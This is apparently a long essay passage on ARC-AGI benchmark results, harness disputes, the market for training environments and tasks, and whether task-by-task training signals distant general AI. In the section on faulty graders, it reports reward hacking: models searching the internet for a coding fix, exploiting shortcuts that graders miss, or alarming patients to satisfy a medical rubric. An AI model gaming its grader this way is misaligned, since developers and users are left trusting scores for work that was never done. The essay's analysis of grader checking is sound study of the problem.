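The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Most approaches stayed below 20% until 2024, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Scores then rose quickly as developers began to train models to reason at length. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the format but combined several rules in one puzzle, so people needed about five minutes instead of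 30 seconds. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second.

A system doesn't have to be general to do well on the ARC-AGI tests. The survey describes a network that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with only 7 million parameters, far too few for a general-purpose language model. The team that won the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a fairly small model, partly by generating artificial puzzles to train it on.

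The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now runs the tests, believes that the leading models have had this kind of practice too. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer could do it. A model writes new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, few of the private test puzzles would contain anything new to the model. In 2019 Chollet had hoped to prevent this by choosing puzzles that were hard to generate artificially.

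The foundation's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, whose reasoning about a puzzle included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are ARC-AGI's number codes for those colours, but the foundation's instructions had not mentioned the codes or the name of the test. So the model was almost certainly trained on ARC-AGI data, though this doesn't show how much the data raised its score. The foundation leaves open whether the training on this data was intentional.

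ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It gets no instructions, so it has to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning, then use this knowledge on harder levels.

The foundation also did more to make the test hard to prepare for. Only 25 of the 135 games are public, and it made the private ones harder and different in kind. It checked that the games were distinct, judging two of them probably too similar if one program could solve both in half the length of two separate programs. This is a practical version of Chollet's idea of measuring novelty by program length.

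The score for each completed level depends on how many actions the system takes:

score = (actions by a typical successful human player ÷ actions by the AI)²

An AI that takes 20 actions where the human takes 10 scores 25%. Thinking between actions does not lower the score. The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. An average person would not finish them all.

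### The rise in scores during 2026

The best models scored below 1% at the launch. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under similar conditions. The table includes some scores from the months between, which the newsletter writer Alberto collected in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at launch) | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
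| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Squaring makes the rise look more sudden. A model that finished every level would score 7.8% with 3.6 times as many actions as the human, 30% with 1.8 times as many, and 63% with 1.26 times as many. But squaring is probably not the main reason for the jump. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Low scores therefore come mostly from levels the model never worked out.

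The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9% when ARC Prize tested it with the context management that OpenAI provides for its own models. This preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

Many reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that these results come from different harnesses. OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol reached 38.3% in OpenAI's own run with preserved reasoning and condensed histories. The fairer comparisons are therefore 7.8% with 62.7%, and roughly 38.3% with 99.9%, both of which show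 a large improvement.

Memory seems to matter more than thinking time. With OpenAI's context management and reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7%, far above its best result in the standard harness. A person who forgot everything except a few notes after each move would also play badly. In a response to OpenAI's results, quoted by The Decoder, Chollet accepted settings that are available to every customer and weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3, but he objected to harnesses built for the test. By that standard, 99.9% is a fair measure of what Astra can do in practice, while 62.7% is more useful for comparing it with other companies' models. EconoTimes was still reporting these two results in late October 2026.

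With the context management, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but it cost much more than the human testers. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus a small bonus for each one they finished.

Counting actions measures only part of what Chollet's formula requires. The number of actions is a reasonable measure of experience within a game, but the test does not measure prior knowledge. The test relies on the assumption that players have little relevant knowledge beforehand. Astra may have needed so few actions because it learns efficiently, or because it already knew a lot about similar games.

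### Did the models learn the games or practise for them?

The best evidence for learning is that the models had to work out each private game's hidden rules, which memorising the public games would not have revealed. An early experiment shows the limits of a ready-made strategy. With a harness that Duke University researchers had built around a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

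ARC Prize's replays also show Astra recording a game's objects, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation of its own. When ARC Prize let Astra run code in another harness, Astra wrote a program to find its way through a maze and extended it after meeting guards and moving patrols. This looks much more like working out a game than remembering one. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

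On the other hand, developers could have trained for the format. ARC Prize published three of the games in July 2025 and the full public set in March 2026, before the scores rose. The games also meet Karpathy's conditions for practice, since a program can restart them, run them quickly and score the result. A developer could build thousands of similar games and use reinforcement learning to reward a model for exploring, planning and discovering rules. ARC Prize calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to keep it off the official leaderboard, but it cannot inspect what a company trained its model on.

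An independent test gives some support to this suspicion. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from that genre of game, though his test cannot identify the data. Witness is also only one benchmark, and differences between single games may be partly due to chance.

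Little is known about how the companies prepared their models. Anthropic had not explained Opus 5's gain when The Decoder reported it, and the article's suggestion of targeted training is conjecture. OpenAI attributed Sol's low score to the test's settings, which does not show what tasks the model had been trained on. ARC Prize did not discuss in its report on Astra whether OpenAI had trained it on similar games. The colour codes in Gemini's reasoning are the most direct evidence of preparation, but they relate to the earlier puzzles.

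Both explanations are probably partly right. A model that had practised on thousands of similar games would still have to work out the rules of each private one, and AlphaZero's shogi network could not do that with Go. People who have played many video games also learn new ones faster. But if this practice improves only the learning of small grid games, developers have added one more skill, and the result fits hypothesis B. The result would support G if the same model also became quicker at learning to use unfamiliar laboratory equipment or a strange accounting system.

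ARC-AGI-3 is therefore only a partial substitute for the untrained domain that would best distinguish the two hypotheses. Chollet suggested a stricter test in 2019. A developer would train a system on one game, and an independent referee would measure how much practice the system needed to learn several related games that the developer had never seen. To test for transfer beyond games, the referee could use office or laboratory tasks and keep both the tasks and their format secret.

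### Whether it matters how a system got its skill

Someone interested in AI's economic effects may think it doesn't matter how efficiently an AI learns. A company that needs its invoices checked cares whether the AI checks them correctly, not whether it learned to do so from ten examples or ten million. Inefficient learning is also less of a problem for software than for people, because a developer can train a model once and run many copies. AlphaZero needed more games of chess than 200 people could play in their lifetimes, but copies of it can use what it learned without repeating those games.

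Chollet largely accepts this. He calls task-specific skill a perfectly appropriate measure when people want a system only to do the task exactly as specified. His foundation describes better harnesses as economically valuable even when they are not progress towards general intelligence. It also expects companies to automate one domain after another wherever they can profitably assemble the data and graders. So a system could have large economic effects while scoring badly on Chollet's measure, and a good score does not guarantee large effects. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work, and that the ARC-AGI-3 scores do not settle whether Astra can do most economically valuable work.

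The usual reply is that jobs keep producing new tasks. A tax adviser has to deal with a new law, a client with an unusual problem and software that changed overnight. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, shows that a skill that depends on practice can fail in new situations. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players in a version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions within days found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet contrasts this with strong human players, who can play well with a new character on the first attempt.

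Even a small share of new tasks can prevent a system from completing most projects on its own. Suppose one task in 20 is unlike anything in the system's training, the system fails at all such tasks but no others, and a project consists of 20 tasks. If new tasks occur at random, only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of projects contain none. The system would do 95% of tasks correctly but need help with nearly two projects in three.

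The strength of this reply depends on how quickly a job changes and how different the new tasks are. If tax law changes once a year, a developer can retrain the model each year, and people can handle the few cases that don't fit. But retraining won't help with a problem that one client has once, so the system has to learn from what it sees during the job, as Astra did in the games. The games had fixed rules and clear goals, though, and each game ended once Astra solved it, while an employee is expected to remember next month what they worked out today.

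## How far money can buy competence in one domain at a time

A system that learns slowly on the job can still do the job well if its developer has trained it beforehand on nearly everything the job involves. Hypothesis B (developers build competence domain by domain) predicts that a developer who spends enough on data, graders and compute can make a model competent in any chosen domain without a general advance, so the model gets no better at work it has not practised.

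For some domains the claim is plainly true. IBM did this for chess in 1997, and DeepMind did it again with AlphaZero by a different method. The dispute is over how many other domains developers could master this way, and at what price. Four conditions have to hold:

- The grader has to be sound, so that an attempt scores well only if it does the job.
- The model has to succeed sometimes before practice begins, because it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail.
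- The practice has to resemble the real work closely enough for the skill to carry over.
- The domain has to change slowly compared with the time needed to build tasks and train on them.

If a model never succeeds at a task, the developer can pay experts to demonstrate it, then fine-tune the model on the demonstrations until it passes occasionally. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter. Several wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% pass rate, a group of 16 attempts has a 28% chance of containing a pass, while a group of 64 has a 73% chance. A developer can therefore also make up for a low pass rate by paying for more attempts.

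### What developers buy and what they pay

The main products are training environments and their tasks. A copy of Airbnb's website might come with the task of finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates, and a program checks the answer. One copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, but a coding environment often has only one task.

Mathematics and code came first, but Barber and Denain's interviewees now see much of the growth in office workflows, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One founder expected demand for these to "explode" in 2026 because the work is valuable and easy to measure. Demand for mathematics tasks may be shrinking because, according to another founder, they are easy to make but improve other skills less.

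| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, in rare cases $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price |
| Compute used to train on one task | about $2,400 |

The price of a simple website comes from *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel's (2026) analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They counted more than 35 companies selling environments and reported that OpenAI had bought copies of hundreds of websites. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost $6 million, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models. The compute figure is an estimate by Mechanize, which sells coding environments and so gains if buyers believe that cheap tasks waste expensive compute. The other prices come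 from Barber and Denain's interviews.

These prices date from around the start of 2026. Later reports mostly give totals, which are hard to reconcile. The best-known total comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates Anthropic's actual spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year and projects three- to fivefold growth into 2026. Even at the top of that range, the total would be under $500 million.

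Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, cites a PitchBook analyst's estimate that the wider trade in expert knowledge is worth at least $17 billion, which could mean either yearly sales or the value of the companies. According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, American suppliers sell roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese developers alone. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reports that investors doubled their valuation of Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, between October 2025 and November 2026. However, valuations reflect investors' expectations and are weak evidence of how much skill the purchases have produced.

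Data still cost much less than compute. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, $1 billion a year for environments would equal 2.5% of the compute bill. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that training, research and internal use, which exclude serving customers, cost at least $5.9 billion in the first half of the year. The share would be about 8% of that spending at the first-half rate.

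So Anthropic could afford several times as many tasks. But Barber and Denain's interviewees thought the hard part was managing the people who make them. Experts are fairly easy to find, but they have to be kept motivated, and someone has to check their work and make sure they aren't having a language model write the tasks. One founder said this was the only thing keeping their company from earning more. A larger budget therefore doesn't immediately buy proportionately more good tasks.

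### What a billion dollars would cover

At $200 to $2,000 each, $1 billion buys between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. But a task is useless until a model trains on it, and at $2,400 of compute per task, the compute usually costs more than the task:

$1 billion ÷ ($2,000 + $2,400) ≈ 230,000 tasks

$1 billion ÷ ($200 + $2,400) ≈ 385,000 tasks

A tenfold difference in the price of a task changes the number by less than a factor of two. This is a good reason to buy expensive tasks even if they are only moderately better.

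O*NET, a database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor, lists roughly 19,000 tasks across about 900 occupations. A billion dollars would cover 12 to 20 practice tasks for each listed task, which makes full coverage of the American economy look close.

A task listed in O*NET is much broader than a practice task. For example, one of the accountant's listed tasks is to examine financial statements for accuracy and compliance with reporting standards. That covers thousands of situations, in different industries and with different mistakes to find, while a practice task covers one. In programming, AI developers have used far more than 20 practice tasks per listed task. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Dividing a programmer's job into 25 O*NET tasks gives about 1,000 practice tasks for each.

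Covering all 19,000 tasks at the same density would take 19 million practice tasks. At $2,600 to $4,400 each, including compute, they would cost $49 billion to $84 billion, which is about 1.25 to just over 2 years of Anthropic's compute spending at its latest rate. If each took an expert ten hours to write and check, the work would occupy 95,000 people full-time for a year. Gold reports that tens of thousands of experts already work with Mercor, so a workforce of that size is conceivable, though many of those experts presumably work only a few hours a week.

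The estimate could be far too high or far too low. It would be too high if practice transfers within a domain, so that a model that has learned to check a retailer's accounts needs little more training to check a hotel's. Surge AI's 1,700 tasks were enough to raise Kimi K2.7 Code's scores on a range of programming benchmarks. In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) trained another of Xiaomi's models on different numbers of coding tasks. The model passed 10.0% of the tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark before training, 17.6% after training on 1,000 tasks, 19.1% after 3,000 and 21.7% after 5,545. About two thirds of the gain came from the first 1,000. If Toner's guess about small sets of hand-picked examples is right, the cost would be lower still.

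On the other hand, the estimate leaves out the cost of the environments, and harder tasks need more attempts and so more compute. It also assumes that a model can be trained in nursing and plumbing on a computer, and that a model which can do each part of a job can do the whole job. In SWE-CoWork's simulated company, agents lost track of requirements between one part of a job and the next.

Prices in programming are also a poor guide to prices elsewhere, because programmers have left a lot of material that computers can turn into tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe a public pipeline that starts with 450,000 pull requests and keeps the roughly 21,000 that have a clear description and tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. Ye and colleagues create tasks from code alone. An AI agent removes a working function from an existing program, describes what the function did, and runs the original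 program to find the correct results for the tests. Lawyers also have archives of contracts, but they can't run a contract to check whether it would have protected the client.

Whether a developer will pay also depends on how many people need the skill. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) stresses how specific the purchases are. Suppliers advertise for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. He infers from such spending that models learn very inefficiently, but adds that this may not matter commercially, because a developer can spread the cost over billions of uses.

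Suppose a skill takes 10,000 practice tasks at $4,400 each, or $44 million, and the developer earns $2 per use after running costs. The developer would break even after 22 million uses. Spreadsheet work would reach that number quickly, but a craft with 500 practitioners who each do 200 jobs a year would take 220 years. Unless the price falls, developers can be expected to buy competence in common work first and, for rare work, to rely on whatever skills transfer from other domains.

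The price of competence in a domain may well fall. ChinaTalk notes that environments lose value as models improve, because a developer can soon have a model such as GPT-6 Astra produce the example slides, or even build the slide-making environment, instead of paying a supplier. But the price would then have fallen because of a better general model, so the purchase would no longer show what money can do without general progress.

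### Why faulty graders raise the price

Training reinforces whatever scores well, including attempts that pass without doing the work. Developers call this reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees gave examples from coding, where a model may search the internet for the solution or find the official fix in the project's later history. This can happen without anyone intending it, because if an attempt happens to use a shortcut and the grader passes it, training makes that shortcut more likely next time.

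Suppose one attempt in a group of 16 solves the task properly and three use a shortcut that the grader misses. DeepSeek's algorithm gives all four the same weight, so three quarters of the reinforcement goes to the shortcut. After a few rounds the model may rarely attempt the real solution, while the developer sees only a rising score.

Suppliers have to try to break their own graders, which one founder told Barber and Denain takes "many many iterations". Ye and colleagues automated much of the work. They ran each task's tests twice on the unfinished program and four times on the original, and kept the task only if the tests always failed on the unfinished program and always passed on the original. One AI agent then searched the environment for leaked copies of the answer. Another compared several solutions with the task description to look for good ones that the tests rejected or bad ones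 that they accepted. Finally, the researchers dropped every task that a strong model always passed or always failed.

The remaining tasks were much more useful for training. A model trained on about 8,000 tasks from before these checks scored 17.1% on DeepSWE, slightly less than the model trained on 1,000 checked tasks. But on the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the model trained on the full checked set scored only 0.6 points higher than the one trained on unchecked tasks. The unchecked tasks had not gone through any stage of filtering, so how much of the difference came from faulty graders is unknown. Some of the tasks may have been too easy or too hard for the model to learn from.

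The compute bill makes checking worthwhile. Suppose that tasks cost $1,000 each and that 30% are faulty, which is the share OpenAI estimated for SWE-bench Pro. A developer who trains on all of them pays $3,400 per task, or about $4,860 per sound task. If it spends $500 on checking each one and discards the faulty ones before training, a sound task costs:

($1,000 + $500) ÷ 0.7 + $2,400 ≈ $4,540

Checking is cheaper in this example as long as it costs less than $720 per task, even if the faulty tasks do no harm. They probably do harm, so a developer should be willing to pay more.

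In other domains, people have to check the answers. Mercor's experts consult others in their field, write a scoring rubric, and grade answers with it. Gold describes Alice Chiao, an emergency doctor who poses questions from her own practice and corrects answers that are misleading, unsafe or alarmist. If a rubric rewards thorough warnings but doesn't penalize alarmism, a model can raise its score by frightening patients who have a cough. Another doctor has to notice this, and experts can earn hundreds of dollars an hour. Reward hacking therefore raises the price most in domains that were already expensive to grade.

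Some people expect capabilities to jump once developers get good environments, because developers have so far scaled up compute on environments that are often poor. A post on Redwood Research's blog sets out this argument but calls such a jump unlikely. Ye and colleagues found that better tasks helped modestly, with a gain of about 5 points on DeepSWE over unchecked tasks.

### How much past progress came from purchased data

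Some of the AI progress that people credit to better methods may come from spending on data. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Forecasters usually split AI progress into growth in compute and "algorithmic progress", which is whatever compute does not explain. Millidge thinks that much of this remainder comes from better data, and that forecasters should count data separately.

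Millidge's main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3. He writes that the two have almost the same architecture and training setup, but that Qwen3 performs vastly better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data included huge numbers of artificial mathematics problems, programs and multiple-choice questions like those in benchmarks. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark tests that. In his view, recent gains reflect billions of dollars paid to doctors, scientists and other experts for questions and worked answers aimed at the skills developers measure.

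Millidge acknowledges that he argues from experience and offers no detailed evidence. He also counts RLVR as a real algorithmic advance, though one that relies on good data. He proposes training a 2022 architecture and a 2025 architecture on data from each year, with the same compute for all four runs, which would settle much of the matter. If he is right, changing the data will affect performance far more than changing the architecture. But "better data" would include both text that teaches broadly useful reasoning and practice aimed at a single test. To tell these apart, the experiment would need unfamiliar tasks as well as the usual benchmarks.

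The history of OpenAI's models partly fits his account. Kourabi and Patel report that the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If they are right, 18 months of gains came from later training, not a better base model. But those gains may not have come domain by domain, because reinforcement learning on mathematics and code may have improved reasoning more widely, as it did in Huan and colleagues' experiment. The record is compatible with both the deep and the contingent worlds that Epoch AI describes.

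GPT-4's large improvement over GPT-3.5 at chess is a smaller and cleaner example. Many people took it as a sign of growing general ability. According to remarks attributed to Karpathy, GPT-4 improved because someone at OpenAI had added a large collection of chess games to the training data. The account is secondhand, and only a copy of GPT-4 trained without the games could show how much they contributed. But it illustrates how an outsider can mistake the effect of adding data in one domain for a general advance. The games also cost almost nothing, since players had been recording and sharing them for generations.

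### AlphaFold and self-driving cars

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is perhaps the most impressive case of competence in a single scientific domain. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most proteins in a blind international contest about as accurately as experiments could measure them.

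All four conditions held. Biologists had been depositing measured structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971, and it held about 170,000 by the time DeepMind trained the program. A computer can grade a prediction by comparing it with the measured structure. New proteins follow the same physics as old ones, and predicting a protein's structure doesn't change it.

DeepMind paid for very little of the archive of protein structures it used to train AlphaFold. If the laboratory work for an average structure cost $100,000, the whole archive cost $17 billion, most of it public money. A company that wanted to do the same for commercial negotiation would have to create the archive first, and would struggle to define a correct negotiation.

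The archive alone was not enough, either. DeepMind's 2018 version of AlphaFold had access to most of the same structures but was far less accurate than the later one, for which DeepMind had to design a new network around the geometry of proteins. This is still consistent with the claim, since the design was specific to proteins and did not make other programs better at tasks like translation. But it means that "enough spending" has to include research that may fail.

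Self-driving cars are a weaker example of money buying competence, because it took well over a decade and the result does not extend to every road. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since added other cities one at a time. General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. In 2026, driverless taxis still operate only in particular cities.

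Driving is hard to grade because the worst failures are rare, even though everyone agrees that a crash is bad. Suppose that human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, which is close to the American rate. A car as dangerous as a human driver would drive *m* million miles without causing a death with probability e^(−*m*/100). That probability doesn't fall to 5% until 300 million miles, so even a perfect car would have to drive that far before its developer could be 95% confident, from deaths alone, that it was at least as safe as a human driver. Developers use near misses and simulated crashes as substitutes, but they have to show that these predict real crashes.

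Dwarkesh Patel notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even counting all 16 years of the teenager's earlier experience, he estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand times as much data. Regulation and, in Tesla's case, the limited computers inside the cars may explain some of the slow progress. Still, driving is only one of about 900 occupations and has taken many billions of dollars, which is a reason not to read too much into the billion-dollar calculation.

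### Hammers, colleagues and the simulation gap

A developer could avoid most of the cost of real driving if simulated driving were just as good. Timothy Lee, in the newsletter Understanding AI, calls the difference between the two the sim-to-real gap, a term from robotics. He thinks this gap will keep AI from transforming most office professions in 2027 the way it transformed programming in 2026.

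His argument starts with robots. The company Figure trained a simulated robot to walk by reinforcement learning, collecting what it described as years of practice in a few hours. A real robot could then walk without any adjustments. The same method worked badly when researchers tried to teach a robot to hammer a nail. A floor is easy to simulate accurately because it stays still whatever the robot does. Simulating hammering requires modeling the forces and friction between the hand and the hammer, and a small error can teach the robot a technique that works only in the simulation. A rope or a half-full glass of wine is even harder to simulate.

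Where simulation fails, a company has to pay people to operate robots by hand and record the movements, or deploy robots that work poorly and let them improve. Both methods are slow. Dwarkesh Patel writes that even millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough for complex, open-ended work, although a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm within hours. The hardware seems capable of more than the software can make it do.

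Lee groups programming, mathematics and Go with walking, as tasks that developers can simulate faithfully. A programming language has exact rules, so code that runs in training will run the same way at work. He argues that most office jobs are more like hammering, because they involve other people and the outside world, which developers cannot simulate faithfully.

The results on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, seem to count against him. The score is the share of comparisons in which expert graders rate a model's work as at least equal to a human professional's. The best score was 47.6% when the test came out in 2025 and more than 85% a year later. But each task supplies the relevant documents and asks for a finished product, such as a spreadsheet with the likely data-entry errors marked. The test leaves out getting information from other people, such as calling a supplier to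 ask about an odd invoice. SWE-CoWork's simulated company included this part of the job, which lowered GPT-6 Astra's score.

Even existing environments without people in them can differ from the real thing. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many suppliers use AI to quickly make buggy copies of websites, which are useless for training. A good copy can also go out of date when the real site changes, and the site's owner may not cooperate. Amazon blocks most AI agents and has sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent, so a model could master a copy of Amazon's site but never get to use that skill on the real one.

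Still, the comparison between a colleague and a hammer has limits. Language models learned from a vast record of people writing to each other, so developers already have a rough simulator of a client or a manager. Small errors may also do less damage, since a slightly wrong estimate of friction can make a hammer slip, but most people answer a slightly awkward email much as they would a polished one. And in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, general-purpose models persuaded real people better than champion debaters did. That is hard to reconcile with the view that work involving other people is out of reach.

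Lee's argument is stronger for work where relationships build up over months or the other side has reasons to mislead. A model that practises selling to simulated customers could learn phrases that persuade language models but annoy real people. Its developers wouldn't notice the problem during training, because the simulated customers would keep buying.

Developers can also train models on real work instead of simulations. Cursor can build training tasks from what users do in its programming tool, and Kourabi and Patel point out that Google can see how hundreds of millions of people use its documents and spreadsheets. This removes the gap between simulated and real work, but real customers don't let a model try the same request 64 times, and they notice the bad attempts.

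## What task-by-task training implies about how near general AI is

If a model could learn from a few attempts at real work, as a new employee does, developers would have much less need for simulated workplaces. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues from this that the heavy spending on task-by-task training is a sign that general AI is not close. By general AI he means something like systems that could completely automate 95% of jobs in knowledge work. His argument has four premises:

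1. AI developers pay to train models in advance on particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel.
2. Either models will soon learn on the job by themselves, or they will not.
3. If they will, the advance training is pointless.
4. If they will not, general AI is not imminent.

Anyone who accepts all four claims should not both expect general AI soon and put great hopes in task-by-task training. Patel adds that developers' spending shows they do not expect general AI soon, since they would hardly pay to teach models Excel if they thought the models were about to learn it unaided. He still expects general AI within a decade or two.

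### Skills that differ from one laboratory to the next

Patel supports the claim that general AI requires learning on the job with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks such training would not be worth the effort, because it would have to fit the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and the laboratory's next small task would need its own training. He says that people do a hundred things a day that need judgement or local knowledge, and these vary from day to day even for one person. No fixed set of skills would therefore be enough to automate a single job.

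The task may also change before the training has saved as much time as it took. Suppose the biologist spends two hours labelling dots, an engineer spends 16 hours training and checking a classifier, and the classifier then saves the biologist ten minutes a day. The laboratory recovers the 18 hours after 108 working days, or about five months. If it changes its staining method every three months, it never recovers them.

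The example is less persuasive for models that can follow instructions. The laboratory could give such a model a written description and a few labelled images with every new slide, without training it. The model would learn only while that material remained in its input, and it might not be accurate enough. Still, models can already learn on the job in this limited way.

### Partial learners

Patel's two options cover every case only because they don't specify how well a model must learn. Advance training is pointless only if models learn about as well as people do. If they learn somewhat worse, the training is still useful, and general AI may not be far off. For example, a model might pick up a client's preferences from its own notes but be unable to master an unfamiliar program without advance training.

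Patel's own forecast implies that partial learners are likely for years. He compares learning on the job with learning from examples in a prompt, which GPT-3 showed in 2020 and developers are still improving. He expects companies to make a start on learning on the job soon, but to need another 5 to 10 years to reach human level. He also cites Beren Millidge's suggestion that specialised agents might learn on the job and bring what they learned back to a central model. In the Effective Altruism Forum version of his essay, Patel expects diminishing returns from this, because the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal and the next thousand less. In that future, learning on the job would partly replace the training environments that developers buy, but they would still be training models on one kind of work after another.

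Task-by-task training might even produce better learners, because a model that has practised in thousands of different environments may have learned how to approach an unfamiliar one. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 could be an example. If this effect is strong, the spending that Patel treats as a sign of slow progress could make further spending of this kind unnecessary.

### Why a developer might buy training that will soon be obsolete

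Even an AI that learned perfectly would benefit from some advance training, because its developer can teach a skill once for all copies. If a million copies that cannot share what they learn each spend $50 of computation learning the same spreadsheet program, the total cost is $50 million.

Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, and thinks that sharing knowledge between copies will be one of AI's great advantages. But he argues that people underrate how many skills are specific to one company or situation. This is a good defence of his claim that advance training cannot automate whole jobs, but it does not make the training pointless.

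Developers may also want revenue now, whatever they expect later. If a developer spends $12 million on training for spreadsheet work and earns an extra $2 million a month, it recovers the money in six months. If models can learn such work unaided after two years, the developer has still made a net $36 million. So it would buy the training whether it expected such models in two years or in ten. If the chance of buying is 0.90 when it expects them in two years and 0.95 when it expects them in ten, the purchase is only weak evidence that it holds the longer forecast, with a likelihood ratio of less than 1.06 to 1.

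Patel addresses one other motive for training models on many tasks, which is to build an automated AI researcher. He points out that automating Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, doesn't require a consultant's skill with PowerPoint slides. The skill isn't needed, but income from slide-making can pay for computers that the researchers use. A developer signing a ten-year contract for training tasks would be more revealing, because the contract would pay off only if models continued to need those tasks.

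Patel quotes Millidge in support, but Millidge draws a milder conclusion. He compares developers' purchases of training examples to the era of expert systems, when programmers wrote specialists' knowledge into programs by hand, and says the purchases moved him "slightly" towards a longer forecast. That seems about right, because the number of examples a model needs is better evidence of how well it learns than a developer's willingness to pay for them.

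### Revenue as a measure of usefulness

Patel also points to AI's modest economic effect outside coding, which he attributes to what models cannot do rather than to the common explanation that companies adopt technology slowly. He quotes Steven Byrnes, who observes that skilled and enterprising immigrants join an economy immediately and says that general AI could do the same. An AI employee could read a company's messages and files within minutes, and a firm could avoid the risk of a bad hire by copying one that had already proved itself. Patel concludes that companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on AI if it matched knowledge workers, who together earn tens of trillions.

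He put AI companies' revenue four orders of magnitude below that level. The gap is closer to a factor of about 1,000, because a ten-thousandth of $30 trillion is only $3 billion, and OpenAI alone was earning more than that. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Growing 1,000-fold would take 5.9 years at the 2024 rate, 4.5 years at the 2025 rate and 3.3 years at the early 2026 rate.

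Such growth rarely lasts, and Patel expects revenue in the hundreds of billions by 2030 without full automation of knowledge work. But growth rates were rising when Todd wrote, which does not fit Patel's remark that models become useful only as fast as people who think general AI is far off predict.

### Coding as a cause of general AI

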